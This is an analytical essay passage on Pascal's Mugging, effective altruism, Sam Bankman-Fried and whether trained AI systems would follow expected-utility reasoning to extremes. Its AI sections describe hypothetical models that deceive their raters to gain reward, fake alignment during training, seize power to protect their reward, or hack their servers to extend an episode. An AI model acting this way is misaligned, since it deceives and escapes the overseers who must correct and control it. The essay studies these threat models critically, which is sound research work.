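The mugger then warns Pascal that tiny chances of affecting humanity's future will decide his choices for the rest of his life. Suppose Pascal is choosing between two shops, and the route to one passes a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the shop on that route uses calming blue packaging, while the other uses aggressive orange, which might someday provoke a politician into a rash decision. The mugger answers with Yudkowsky's point that such risks are very unlikely to cancel exactly, and that the remainder outweighs everything else about the shopping trip.

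Monton's threshold doesn't stop Pascal from buying the pint, because the probability of 10^-15 is twice the threshold. Smith and Kaczmarek could still call the brewery story far-fetched, but it breaks no law of nature. A policy against exploitation applies to the pint but not to the shops, where no one is trying to exploit him. Cluster thinking applies to both. Only one flimsy story favours buying the pint, and everything Pascal knows about strangers in pubs counts against it. In the case of the shops, his guesses about envoys and packaging are too fragile to outweigh the length of the drive.

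The harder task is to refuse the pint without also refusing to fund real work on pandemics or other catastrophes. The size of the chance can't distinguish the two cases. Thorstad quotes an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. If every dollar contributes equally, a one-dollar donation has a 10^-14 chance of averting it, only ten times Pascal's chance of saving humanity with a pint.

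*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a forum post, suggests a better test. Its decision-maker will act on a small chance if given a good reason to believe in it, but not merely because she can't rule it out. She refuses the mugger but may still vote, because she can estimate her chance of deciding an election from the number of voters. She would also refuse the pint, since Pascal made up his one in a billion and one in a million when the mugger pressed him. Greaves and MacAskill's figure has to pass the same test, and Thorstad doubts that the larger case for longtermism passes it.

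The test is more demanding than falling back on intuition. A strange conclusion is enough to trigger that reflex, whether or not there is evidence for it. Karnofsky writes that he at first resisted some claims about global catastrophic risks because they seemed to rest on naive chains of logic. He came to regard them as extremely important after learning that they had much more research behind them than he had thought.

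## When do people follow a theory to its extreme conclusions?

Karnofsky changed his mind because of research, but other people accept much stranger conclusions only because a theory they believe implies them. The best-known recent example is Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Until FTX collapsed, he was one of the largest donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers.

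### Double or nothing

The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Bankman-Fried in January 2022 for *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler. Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges acts by the total happiness they produce. He also felt "very strongly" that a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare, valuing a gamble with everyone's welfare at exactly its expected value.

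Cowen then asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51 per cent chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried cautioned that a second Earth might not double the value if people from the first would have settled it anyway, and he wondered how anyone could know that this was really the game. Setting those caveats aside, he took "the pure hypothetical". Cowen treated this as a yes to every round and asked whether the game wouldn't end in nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

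Each round multiplies the expected number of worlds by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After n rounds the expected number is 1.02^n, and the chance that anything is left is 0.51^n.

| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | Worlds if it does | Expected worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | about 0.12% | 1,024 | about 1.2 |
| 55 | about 8 in 10^17 | about 3.6 × 10^16 | about 3 |
| 100 | about 6 in 10^30 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 7 |

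By round 55, the chance of survival is lower than the 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that Pascal, in Bostrom's story, gives the mugger of keeping his promise. The player has also staked everyone alive, while Pascal is asked only for his wallet.

Bankman-Fried's reply is correct for any fixed number of rounds, because some chance of survival always remains. But a risk-neutral player has no good place to stop, because a plan to play n + 1 rounds always has a higher expected value than a plan to play n. She has a reason to play again after every win. If she always does, the reply fails, because she is certain to destroy everything eventually.

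Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether any implication of utilitarianism struck him as something that couldn't be right. Bankman-Fried declined to name a limit, but he said that the mathematics becomes confusing once infinite utility is possible, and that nobody he knew of had thought about it and come away satisfied. Even there, he called the problem "a relevant unknown" and didn't claim a right to ignore it.

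His answers are good evidence of what he was willing to endorse, but weaker evidence of what he would have done with a real button, because saying yes on a podcast had no consequences for him.

### What the interview can't explain about FTX

FTX collapsed in November 2022, leaving customers, investors and lenders short by over $11 billion. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy the following year, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026) reports that the court found he had reassured customers that their money was safe while spending it on real estate, political contributions and investments.

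Other people made the connection with expected value. Caroline Ellison, Bankman-Fried's former girlfriend and the head of his trading firm, Alameda Research, testified that he talked about being willing to flip a coin that would destroy the world if he lost, provided that a win would make it twice as good. Marginal Revolution's *Blast from the past, SBF edition* (2023) reproduced a court reporter's note of this. Fortune (2023) reported that she also testified that he thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in his utilitarianism. At his sentencing in 2024, his lawyer said that he made decisions with "math in his head" and without malice. The prosecutor replied that this meant he would do it again if he thought the math justified it, according to Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that Judge Lewis Kaplan said Bankman-Fried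 had weighed the risk of getting caught against the probability of large gains.

Kaplan's reading is plausible, but it is an inference about motive. People also spend other people's money on real estate without following any theory. A utilitarian who counted the customers' losses and the damage to every cause he funded might well have calculated that the fraud was a terrible bet.

Ellison's account shows how hard it is to isolate a theory's influence. She testified that Bankman-Fried's views slowly affected hers, and that when she joined Alameda she wouldn't have believed that within a few years she would be sending false balance sheets to lenders. At her own sentencing, she blamed her failure to stop the fraud on her admiration for him and a lack of courage. "I'm sorry I wasn't brave," she said (Fortune, 2024). Both explanations may be right, and no one can tell from her testimony how much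 each cause contributed.

### The train to crazy town

Many effective altruists accept some counterintuitive conclusions but refuse to go further. Ajeya Cotra described this pattern in an interview while she was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that planned to give away billions of dollars. The foundation split its giving between three outlooks: one focused on people alive now or soon, one that also gave weight to animals, and one focused on the long-term future. The last relied on Bostrom's argument that humanity might one day settle space and become so numerous that keeping this future possible outweighs nearly everything else a donor could do.

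Cotra compared following such arguments to riding "a train going to crazy town". Her colleagues who worked on present-day problems stopped before concluding that preventing extinction is all that matters. She said they mostly had no rival philosophical theory, but felt uncomfortable throwing out all the other goals that had seemed good on a common-sense view of helping people. They still followed such arguments part of the way. Some of them spent the foundation's money on farm animals, on the grounds that there are vastly more of them than people and that helping them is cheap.

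Cotra herself was more in favour of going all in on the long-term future before she followed the same reasoning further. It implied that, before learning how large the universe was, advocates of going all in would have agreed to give up their influence in almost every possible universe to have more of it in the very largest, because more stars mean more at stake. She likened this bargain to the St Petersburg paradox. The reasoning also led to the argument that a vast future would contain many simulations of worlds like ours, so we may be living in one. She came to no firm conclusion about either, but the reasoning had become weirder than she was comfortable with, and this gave her more sympathy for people who had found going all in too weird.

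One effective altruist, in an online discussion of the train, described getting off without having decided to. He had concluded that the best possible future was one in which an AI filled the universe with tiny minds in constant bliss, and that he should devote his life to making this more likely. But he did nothing about it, and when he asked himself why, he realised that the prospect made him sad and worried. He decided that utilitarianism matched his values fairly well in most situations but badly in this one. As in Yudkowsky's response to the mugger, the refusal came first and the explanation afterwards. Someone else in the discussion liked the idea of a universe full of blissful minds, so the two would presumably stop following the theory at different points.

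*Humanizing Expected Value* (2025), an essay on a forum for effective altruists, defends an early step towards the theory's extreme conclusions. In its example, a disease will kill five million people within ten years. Someone choosing a career can become a doctor and save 500 of them, or become a researcher with a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a cure that saves them all. The research has an expected value of 5,000 lives, but it will almost certainly save nobody. The essay defends choosing research by considering a patient's point of view. Her chance of being saved is 1 in 10,000 with the doctor and 1 in 1,000 with the researcher, so she would want the person to choose research.

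The argument is good, but it has no natural stopping place. A commenter pointed out that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving five trillion people has the same expected value, and asked, "Where's the line?" Taking the patient's perspective doesn't answer this. If five trillion people were ill, each would have a 1-in-10-billion chance with the doctor and a one-in-a-billion chance with the researcher, so each would still prefer the researcher, whose odds are ten times better. The essay mentions Pascal's Mugging but sets it aside. One reply sensibly suggested drawing the line where doubts about the numbers begin to matter more than the numbers themselves, but that rule isn't part of the original argument.

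### Trading many values for one

The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls what happens to people who go further "value systematization". In *Value systematization* (Ngo 2023), he defines this as an agent coming to treat its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares it to how physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. His main concern is how AI systems might acquire dangerous goals, but he begins with people.

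According to Ngo, a person who systematises her values has to balance simplicity against conservatism, his term for preserving the values and goals she already has. His clearest example is utilitarians, who start from much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. This one value covers many of the old intuitions and gives clear answers where they gave none, but it contradicts others, so Ngo thinks utilitarianism appeals mostly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. Milder systematising is common. For example, someone who dislikes many separate ways people harm nature may come to think of herself as an environmentalist without giving up much that she valued before.

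Replying to a comment on the post, Ngo described the drawbacks of two ways to handle duties that can conflict. A person can keep both duties, but then she has no procedure for deciding between them. Or she can adopt a simpler value that settles the conflict, but then the duties themselves change. This could explain why a committed utilitarian finds it hard to refuse Cowen's game. Someone who still regards gambling with other people's lives as wrong in itself can refuse to play whatever the expected value is. If she has come to see the rule against such gambling as a rough guide to maximising welfare, she loses her reason to refuse once playing has the higher expected value.

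Most of the time the two would behave alike. Ngo says that utilitarians rarely work out what to do from first principles, and usually pursue intermediate goals they settled on earlier. A commenter under his post doubted that people who call themselves hardcore utilitarians have really systematised their values. They often seemed to him to have a somewhat confused verbal part that conflicts with the other parts and sometimes suppresses them. That description fits the man who planned a universe of bliss and never started on it.

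The urge to systematise also varies between groups. Another commenter under Ngo's post quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who read people stories about taboo acts that harm nobody, including one about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before eating it. Students at the University of Pennsylvania were as likely as the other eleven groups in his study to say that seeing such things would bother them, but they were the only group in which a majority, 73 per cent, tolerated what the man did. A few blocks away, working-class adults outside a McDonald's often couldn't see why Haidt asked them for reasons. The students apparently felt the same disgust and overruled it with a principle about harm. But tolerating a stranger's act required no sacrifice from them, so Haidt's results don't show how many would have followed the principle if it had.

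### Believers who don't act on it

*Reason as memetic immune disorder* (Goetz 2009) argues that most people who hold a demanding doctrine never apply large parts of it. Goetz starts from a book by A. J. Jacobs, who tried to obey every commandment in the Bible for a year. Jacobs found that many were impossible, illegal or embarrassing to follow, such as those to wear tassels and stone adulterers. Between a third and a half of Americans say the Bible is the word of God, but only a handful of them seem troubled by these commandments.

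According to Goetz, people who grow up in a religion learn to set aside the inconvenient parts, explain them away or forget them. Their community tacitly agrees on what its members may ignore. Converts haven't learned any of this. Goetz recalls missionaries' stories about people who read the Bible for the first time and then refused to let women teach them, or decided that everyone in the village must confess every sin they had committed against one another. The missionaries' audience laughed at the converts, who had only taken the text literally. Goetz thinks careful reasoning can have the same effect as conversion, because it removes the blind spots that had made a doctrine safe to live with. Among other things, he suggests paying attention when a conclusion feels repulsive.

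His evidence is mostly anecdotal. He cites a study in which more than half of 75 Muslim terrorists had attended a Western college, and suggests that they learned there to take the Koran's implications seriously. But a study of terrorists doesn't show how many students had the same education and harmed nobody, and living abroad changes much besides how a person reasons. The first commenter on the essay objected that changing religion as an adult already takes zeal, so converts might be more zealous even if they had learned exactly which teachings to ignore.

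Bankman-Fried doesn't fit the pattern neatly either. He agreed with Cowen that his mother is a famous consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, and Cowen imagined him arguing with her about trolley problems at 14. If Goetz is right, growing up with the doctrine should have taught him which of its conclusions not to act on. Perhaps a family that argues about trolley problems instead teaches its children to follow arguments to their conclusions.

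The effective altruists' forum is a better example of the unspoken agreement. The commenter who asked where to draw the line assumed that "we seem to generally agree" that a Pascal's Mugging is a bad reason to do something. A newcomer who reads this learns that she can take expected value seriously and still refuse the mugger.

### What differs between the cases

These are individual cases, not a controlled study. Most are self-reported, and any two differ in several ways at once.

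| Case | Ordinary behaviour to return to | Immediate cost of following the theory | Do others share the theory or accept its verdict? | Part of the person's identity? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal's Mugging | Keeping one's money | The money | Many share the theory, few accept the verdict | Rarely | Almost everyone says they would refuse |
| Cowen's game | None | None | Some utilitarians | Yes | Bankman-Fried accepted |
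| Open Philanthropy's work on present-day problems | Established charitable goals | Abandoning those goals | Colleagues accepted it | Partly | Staff stopped short |
| The universe of bliss | His existing life | Years of work | A few | Yes | He never started |
| Goetz's converts | Their earlier customs | Often high | Fellow converts | Yes | They acted on the doctrine |

Identifying with a theory can't be enough to make people act on it, since the man with the plan for a universe of bliss saw himself as an almost pure utilitarian and still did nothing. Having a lot to lose doesn't always stop people either, if the missionaries' stories are accurate. Cowen's game is unusual because so little stops people from following the theory. They have no habit of refusing to gamble on doubling the Earth, and a podcast guest gives up nothing by agreeing to do it.

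Bankman-Fried's own behavior provides the most informative comparison. In the same interview, he told Cowen how he stopped eating meat. For six months he made no progress. Each day he went to the cafeteria, spent about four minutes thinking about which vegetarian dish he wanted, and bought a steak and cheese sandwich. Then one evening he was eating tofu with a friend who had just become vegetarian, and someone asked whether he was vegetarian too. He said yes, although he had eaten a burger for lunch, and by his account he never ate meat again.

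His moral theory was presumably much the same before and after that evening. He had gone against it by eating a sandwich every day for six months, when following it meant giving up something he wanted at that moment and he had a habit to fall back on. But now he had told other people he was a vegetarian, and he had a rule that left nothing to decide. He credits the rule, because choosing at every meal had overwhelmed him. Telling people may have mattered as much, and we can't separate the two effects using his story.

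The rule then became stricter than the theory required. Cowen asked why a Benthamite shouldn't eat happy Swiss cows. Bankman-Fried had no objection in principle, but he didn't want to spend half an hour at dinner working out whether an animal's life had been good, so he didn't eat meat. Ngo uses the term "value concretization" for the general process in which a broad value narrows into something more specific. Through this process, a person can keep a goal they derived from a theory even where the theory no longer requires it.

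Other people can strengthen an extreme view as well as restrain it. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* quotes the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which introduced an interview with Bankman-Fried by calling his high-risk approach to philanthropy "totally rational but rarely seen". 80,000 Hours argued that someone spending money on herself should prefer a certain $1 billion to a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of nothing, because she will soon run out of useful things to buy, while a donor has many more people to help. This claim is much more modest than the one Cowen tested, but in making it 80,000 Hours told Bankman-Fried's admirers that his attitude to risk was admirable. In November 2022, days after FTX collapsed, it added a notice to the interview withdrawing its endorsement of him as a positive example.

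Scott Alexander reports in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* that a friend knew of a man who took up fundamentalist religion because of Pascal's Wager. The story is second-hand, but it is easier to believe than a story about someone who pays muggers on principle. A church gives a new member weekly routines, the company of other believers and a new way to describe himself, none of which he would get from paying a mugger.

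## Would a trained AI system fall back in the same way?

Yudkowsky posed the mugging as a problem for an AI because he thought an AI, unlike a person, could not refuse first and look for the mistake later. He wrote in 2007 that an AI is its code. If programmers build it to maximise expected utility using the Solomonoff prior and an unbounded utility function, it has no separate common sense to reject an insane result. It will hand over the five dollars, and the same calculation would lead it to hand over the Earth.

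*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay from 2024, suggests nearly the opposite about systems that learn their behaviour through training. It argues that when a learned goal stops making sense, a system may go back to behaving much as it did before, as people do when they refuse the mugger. The comparison takes up only a couple of sentences in a long essay. But if it holds, it would weaken some well-known arguments that AI systems will seize power, because those arguments assume that the systems will pursue an abstract goal wherever it leads.

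### Reward outside training

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, people or programs give the result a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Ajeya Cotra, who described the train to crazy town, has also described how this could end badly. In her story, a company called Magma trains a capable model called Alex on harder and harder work. The people who score Alex have predictable biases, so it sometimes gets a higher score by deceiving them than by being honest. Alex learns to work out what will score well and do it, and so acquires the goal of maximising reward. Once it is working outside human control, it seizes power so that nobody can limit its reward.

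According to *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, this can happen only if Alex has "consequentialist preferences". These are preferences about the state of the world that extend beyond the episode, meaning that they concern what happens after the current training task has ended, and that stay much the same from one task to the next. A system that always wants there to be more diamonds, whatever anyone has asked it to do, has such a preference. An assistant that has to make sure someone is on time for a meeting next Thursday also has a goal that lies days in the future, and it may set reminders and plan around obstacles. But its goal came from the request, and the next request will bring a different one. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* accepts that useful systems will have goals like the assistant's, but doubts that training will by default produce goals like wanting more diamonds.

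Its argument about Alex has four steps:

1. In training, reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the system. Outside training nobody calculates that number, so "get more reward" has no clear meaning there.
2. Alex will seize power for the sake of reward only if it wants something that still exists outside training, such as a high number in a particular data centre. The essay calls this "reward*".
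3. Alex could score just as well in training by caring only about its reward on the current task. A long-term desire for reward* would not raise its scores, and might lower them by competing with the task.
4. Training therefore gives no obvious reason for Alex to extend its idea of reward into reward*. It might instead seek high scores where there are scores, and otherwise behave in ways similar to those that scored well before.

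A system like this would be dishonest. The essay calls it a "narrow sycophant" because it would tell its raters what they wanted to hear. But it would have no standing reason to take over the world.

The essay's other tale is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training only because this serves a hidden long-term goal. One argument for expecting this is that many hidden goals would lead to good behaviour in training, while only one set of goals is right. The essay answers with a parody by the AI researcher Quintin Pope. By the same reasoning, an image generator should secretly draw a llama, delete it, and then draw what the user asked for, because there are so many possible pictures of llamas. The number of possible pictures is irrelevant without some reason to expect a llama at all, and the essay argues that the same is true of hidden goals.

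It supports the fourth step with two comparisons to people. Someone who loses her faith does not devote herself to what God would have wanted if he existed. Someone who finds the conclusions of naive expected utility theory insane keeps her wallet, "rather than following the theory to the hilt".

Expected utility theory clearly implies that people should give the mugger the money, and they refuse because that conclusion seems mad. The former believer is in a different position. She wanted to follow God's wishes, but she no longer believes there is a God, so her goal no longer implies any particular action. Reward outside training is much more like the God she stopped believing in than like the mugger's offer. The essay's argument depends on the goal becoming undefined in this way, so it could be right about reward even if AI systems could not recognise an insane conclusion. But it offers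 little reassurance about a system whose goal stays well defined everywhere, such as saving as many lives as possible, because the mugger's threat is still relevant to that goal.

A commenter under the essay also doubted that a takeover requires preferences beyond the episode. An AI that could hack the computers it runs on could extend its episode indefinitely. Or a typo in one prompt might turn one copy of a system into a single-minded maximiser, which then gave the same prompt to many other copies. Both routes need a very capable system, and the second also needs bad luck. A system without consequentialist preferences could therefore still be dangerous, though this doesn't refute the essay, which claims only that its two tales depend on such preferences.

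### What would a model fall back on?

Long before anyone invented expected utility theory, people had a habit of refusing to give money to strangers who told them wild stories. They can fall back on that habit when the theory fails.

A language model has two likely substitutes for expected utility theory, both of which come from training. It first learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which contains many ordinary plans and, for a famous puzzle like this one, many accounts of people refusing to pay. Further training then rewards it for following instructions and behaving acceptably. For these reasons, the essay predicts that such a model would choose mostly from "human-like" plans. Yudkowsky's remark is still true of the model in one sense, since it contains nothing beyond the numbers that training has adjusted. But nobody wrote an instruction to maximise expected utility into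 those numbers, which encode many dispositions and may include a distrust of people who claim to be wizards.

His worry does apply to an agent such as AIXI, which is designed around an explicit calculation. It would also apply to a trained model that always followed the recommendations of a program that multiplied probabilities by stakes.

The analogy with people has two weak points. First, a person learns the theory after her habits have formed, whereas Alex's habits were themselves formed by reward. Second, if Alex's most basic habit is to work out what will score best, as Cotra expects, then falling back on habit returns it to chasing scores. One reply in the essay's defense is that chasing scores within a task is still a long way from planning to control the world.

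Habits also help only in situations that resemble earlier ones. Everyone is used to keeping their wallet, but Bankman-Fried had no ordinary behaviour to return to when Cowen asked him about a game of doubling the Earth. A system much more capable than people might often face choices like that.

Even in a fairly familiar situation, it may be unclear what counts as behaving as before. The essay describes a rat that has learned to respond to a note by walking three steps to a lever and pressing it. If the rat starts six steps away, it will probably walk six steps and press the lever rather than walk three steps and paw the air. It has learned an aim as well as some movements. A model that returns to "previously rewarded behaviour" might likewise repeat its old actions or pursue its old aims, and only repeating the actions is reliably harmless.

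### Would pressure make it coherent?

Yudkowsky and another AI researcher, Stephen Omohundro, have given a reason to expect capable systems to lose their jumble of habits. A system with inconsistent preferences is open to money pumps, which a competent system would avoid. Developers and competitors will work hard to make systems competent, so advanced AI should end up behaving as if it maximised expected utility.

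But exploitation does not enforce all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Nobody has found a money pump for Continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a cent to avoid a risk, however small, which may be foolish but is not a sure loss. Completeness is also hard to enforce. Suppose someone can't rank a job in Paris against a job near her parents, and an extra dollar of salary for either job wouldn't decide it. A trader might move her from Paris to her parents' town and then back to Paris on a slightly lower salary. She can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down, a rule that never requires her to act against her preferences.

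An agent that can be exploited also loses nothing unless somebody exploits it. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, and companies survive anyway.

It is also easy to count as an expected utility maximiser, because any behaviour fits some utility function. Even the woman who pays for a series of trades that lead from an apple back to an apple can be described as wanting a different fruit at each moment and getting it. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* points out that fitting a utility function to a system afterwards is very different from showing that the system works by maximising a fixed one.

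A coherent system need not pay the mugger, because one with a bounded utility function satisfies all four axioms and can refuse. Pressure from competition also seems to favour refusal, since a system that gives money to anyone who names a large number has an expensive and obvious fault. Developers would probably notice that fault long before they noticed a gap in the system's preferences about jobs, but they might correct only the cases they tested. A model could learn to turn away wizards and still follow a long chain of reasoning into funding a research project that is just as unlikely to succeed.

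On the essay's reading of his later remarks, Yudkowsky's deeper reason for expecting consistent goals is his view that effective thought consists of searching for plans and scoring their results. On this view, an assistant that is reliably helpful across many tasks must choose plans by a constant standard, which amounts to a utility function. The essay replies that the standard could be something like "do what the user asks, within certain limits", which stays the same while the outcomes the system works towards keep changing.

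A commenter objected that one of those limits, harmlessness, is itself a lasting preference about the world. The essay's author answered that it could work as a filter that removes harmful options, without the system ever aiming at a world free of harm. The commenter saw little difference between a filter and a preference, but the difference is large in Pascal's Mugging. A system that only filters its own actions can refuse the mugger, because it isn't the one threatening anybody, while a system that aims for as little harm in the world as possible has to take his 3^^^^3 victims into account.

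Ngo's account of value systematization suggests that a model might also merge its many rewarded habits into one broad aim, as utilitarians do. The essay argues, however, that the result depends on which values are simple for the system to represent. If a model has learned to accept correction from people, and this habit is hard to restate as a desire for some outcome, systematizing its values might make accepting correction its most basic value.

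### Rules that no amount of value can override

Developers could also try to train a system to be usefully incoherent. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes giving AI systems absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. Almost every act carries some slight risk of killing someone, so a ban on all risk would rule out almost everything. Barrington's system therefore calculates how seriously each act is expected to violate duty, rounds the result, and uses expected value only to choose among acts with the same rounded result.

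This breaks an axiom. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, with exactly one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, firing would kill her, but not firing would lead to many other deaths. If any other chamber is loaded, firing would only frighten her. If Ronnie knew that the first chamber was loaded, his duty not to kill would forbid firing. If he knew that a different chamber was loaded, he would have no reason to frighten her. But if he doesn't know which chamber is loaded, the 1 per cent risk of killing her may round to zero, in which case he should fire because of the lives he might save.

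Barrington argues that training would not push a system out of this pattern. Suppose a painkiller cures headaches but has a 50 per cent chance of killing the patient. Developers could penalise the system for prescribing it even when it works. Or they could train one part of the system to seek value and another to veto unacceptable risks, so that the first part learned not to propose them. In either case, the system would gain nothing by starting to maximise expected value. The argument that a system benefits from coherence assumes that reward depends only on outcomes, which isn't true in these cases.

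That is a good answer to the claim that coherence is inevitable, but it gives limited protection against muggers. Handing over five dollars breaks no duty, so the constraints leave that choice to expected value. The constraints could even give muggers a new way to exploit the system. Barrington rounds small expected violations down to zero but leaves small probabilities as they are, because a slight risk of killing a billion people should count for more than the same risk of killing one. A stranger could tell the system that its next action has a minute chance of setting off a device that kills 3^^^^3 people. The expected violation would be far too large to round to zero, and avoiding it would take priority over everything else.

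### Rewriting the utility function

An AI might also remove the weakness on its own. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips. An agent claims to control an infinitely large universe and threatens to destroy all the paperclips in it unless the AI hands over a tiny amount of resources. Even a 10^-12 probability that the threat is credible could make the AI comply. They suggest that the AI might change its utility function so that giving in to such threats no longer maximised utility.

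An AI would normally protect its goals, because it would judge any change to them by the goals it already had. Miller and colleagues describe three conditions that would usually have to hold before it changed them. It must expect the change to produce better results by its existing goals, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its utility function. A public change that made the AI refuse threats might meet all three, since nobody gains by threatening an AI they can see will not give in.

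A person who refuses the mugger doubts the theory, but this AI would follow the theory throughout and so inherit its problem. Like a fanatic considering a policy of refusal, it would make the change only if it thought the change would make vast losses less likely overall, and it has almost no evidence about whether it would.

The form of the change would also matter. In the paper's opening story, the AI gives itself "enormous disutility" from giving in to blackmail. If that penalty is a fixed number, a mugger can name a larger number. The AI would need a limit on utility, or a ban on yielding to threats whatever the stakes. A ban requires a definition of a threat, which the authors admit is difficult because a barista also withholds a latte until the customer pays $3.95. Deterrence also wouldn't help the AI with long shots that involve no other agent, such as research on positronium computers.

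### Twenty-eight models and a coin

Experiments on language models can test some of this directly. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) offered 28 models the St Petersburg game, with prizes starting at $2. The researchers asked each model 30 times for the most it would pay to play, at a temperature of 0.7 (a setting that adds some randomness to the answers), and took its median bid. The game's expected value is infinite, but 26 of the 28 models named a finite sum, and the median across models was $10. At a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness, 25 models named a finite sum, and the median was $20.

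The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, with a prize of 2^20 dollars if none landed heads. This version has an expected value of $21, one dollar for each toss and one for the final prize. Most models now bid exactly $21. The researchers classed 26 of the 28 models as "computationally rational" at the higher temperature and 25 at the lower, though the label also covers infinite bids and bids that the game makes infeasible.

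They conclude that the models resemble people only on the surface. Hayden and Platt's bidders hardly changed their bids when the prize was capped, whereas the models apparently used the expected value once the cap made it finite. The models may therefore have bid low in the original game largely because they had learned that people name small numbers.

Another possible reading is that the models follow the formula and drop it only where its answer is absurd. Twenty-one dollars looks like a more reasonable price for a game than an infinite sum. On this reading, the models fit the definition of falling back better than Hayden and Platt's bidders, who may never have started from the theory. A result from another version supports this reading. The prompt told the models to work out the expected value before bidding, and 23 of the 28 still named a finite sum. The researchers had already excluded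 models that couldn't calculate the expected value correctly, so these models could work out that it was infinite and still bid something like $10. Similarly, one person told Hayden and Platt that a completely rational player would pay anything, but bid $1.50.

Other results count against this reading. When the prompt stated how much money the model had, either $100 or $10,000, the researchers classed 13 of the 28 models as computationally rational, meaning they bid roughly all of it, or infinity. Someone who pays $10,000 for a single game has a 98 per cent chance of winning $64 or less. When the prompt gave the model $10,000 and allowed it 100 games, about half of the models bid $100 a game, the most they could afford. A player who did that would usually lose more than $8,000. The formula's recommendations are absurd in these cases too, and many models followed them. The models' choices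 seem to have depended on whether the problem contained a definite number at which the formula could stop.

The prompt may also have influenced the low bids. It included an instruction to give a specific number, with "10, 20, 100" as examples, and the median bids were $10 and $20. But the medians were the same in the version where the models had to give the expected value first, and the answer format in that version had no example numbers. A simpler possibility is that the models learned to bid low from accounts of this game in their training data, since most accounts mention that people would pay very little.

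Whatever the cause, a model that bids $10 for the full game and $21 for the short one is making a mistake, because the full game never pays less. The two games pay the same unless the first 20 tosses all land tails, and in that case the full game pays at least twice as much. A person who used expected value except when it is infinite could make the same mistake, so it is a risk of dropping a theory at one point without replacing it.

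Testing more limits would help distinguish the explanations. With 100 tosses the expected value is $101, and with 10,000 tosses it is $10,001. If a model's bids rose with the formula up to some price and then dropped back to $10, that would be good evidence of falling back. If they rose to $10,001, the model would just be bidding whatever finite number the formula produced.

Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to respond helpfully, seems to make models more cautious without giving them people's habits. The researchers compared three models with versions of themselves from before this training. At a temperature of 0, the tuned versions bid less in 25 of 48 comparisons and more in only 5. The number of response patterns that tracked the mathematical limits fell from 17 of 42 to 8, while the number that counted as human-like rose only from 2 to 5. At the higher temperature,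 human-like patterns fell from 3 to 1. Adding "Imagine you are a human" to the prompt had a somewhat larger effect, raising human-like patterns from 13 to 27 out of 112.

### Stories and formulas

The wording of a gamble can affect a model's choice more than the numbers in it. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested whether models take more risks when they are losing, as Kahneman and Tversky found that people do. Five models chose between a certain half point, an even chance of one point and a one-in-four chance of two points, all with an expected value of half a point. In a story about a championship match, the models took the biggest gamble 86 per cent of the time when their team was behind and less than 1 per cent of the time when the scores were level. A story about changing careers had the opposite effect. The models chose the safe option 87 per cent of the time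 when the story stressed losses and 42 per cent when it stressed gains.

Payne then removed the stories and gave two of the models the same choices in mathematical notation. Every time, both answered that the options were equally good.

Payne concludes that the models' biases come from the language of the stories and override their mathematical ability. The evidence for overriding is weak, because the options had equal expected value, so calculating it could not settle the choice. Some of the choices also make sense. With the scores level and two minutes left, a guaranteed half-point lead wins the championship, so a coach who wants to win should take it. Still, the contrast between stories and notation suggests that a model might accept the mugger's offer when it is written as an equation but refuse it when it is told as a story.

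At ordinary stakes, models can behave quite like expected utility maximisers. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of programming jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that each model could do about half of them. Before deciding whether to accept a job, the model estimated its chance of success. Its decisions were roughly what expected utility theory would recommend given those estimates, but the estimates were too high, so many models accepted too many jobs. If such a model met the mugger, its safety would depend on the probability it gave his story, and a slight overestimate would be enough to make it pay.

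Smaller models are much less consistent. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on simple choices in which the right action follows from a probability and two costs. In one case, the model decides whether to offer support to a student who may be about to drop out of university. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if it thinks the chance of dropping out is above 100/(100 + 1,000), or about 9 per cent. When they had to answer without reasoning first, the models contradicted their stated probabilities in a quarter to a half of their decisions.

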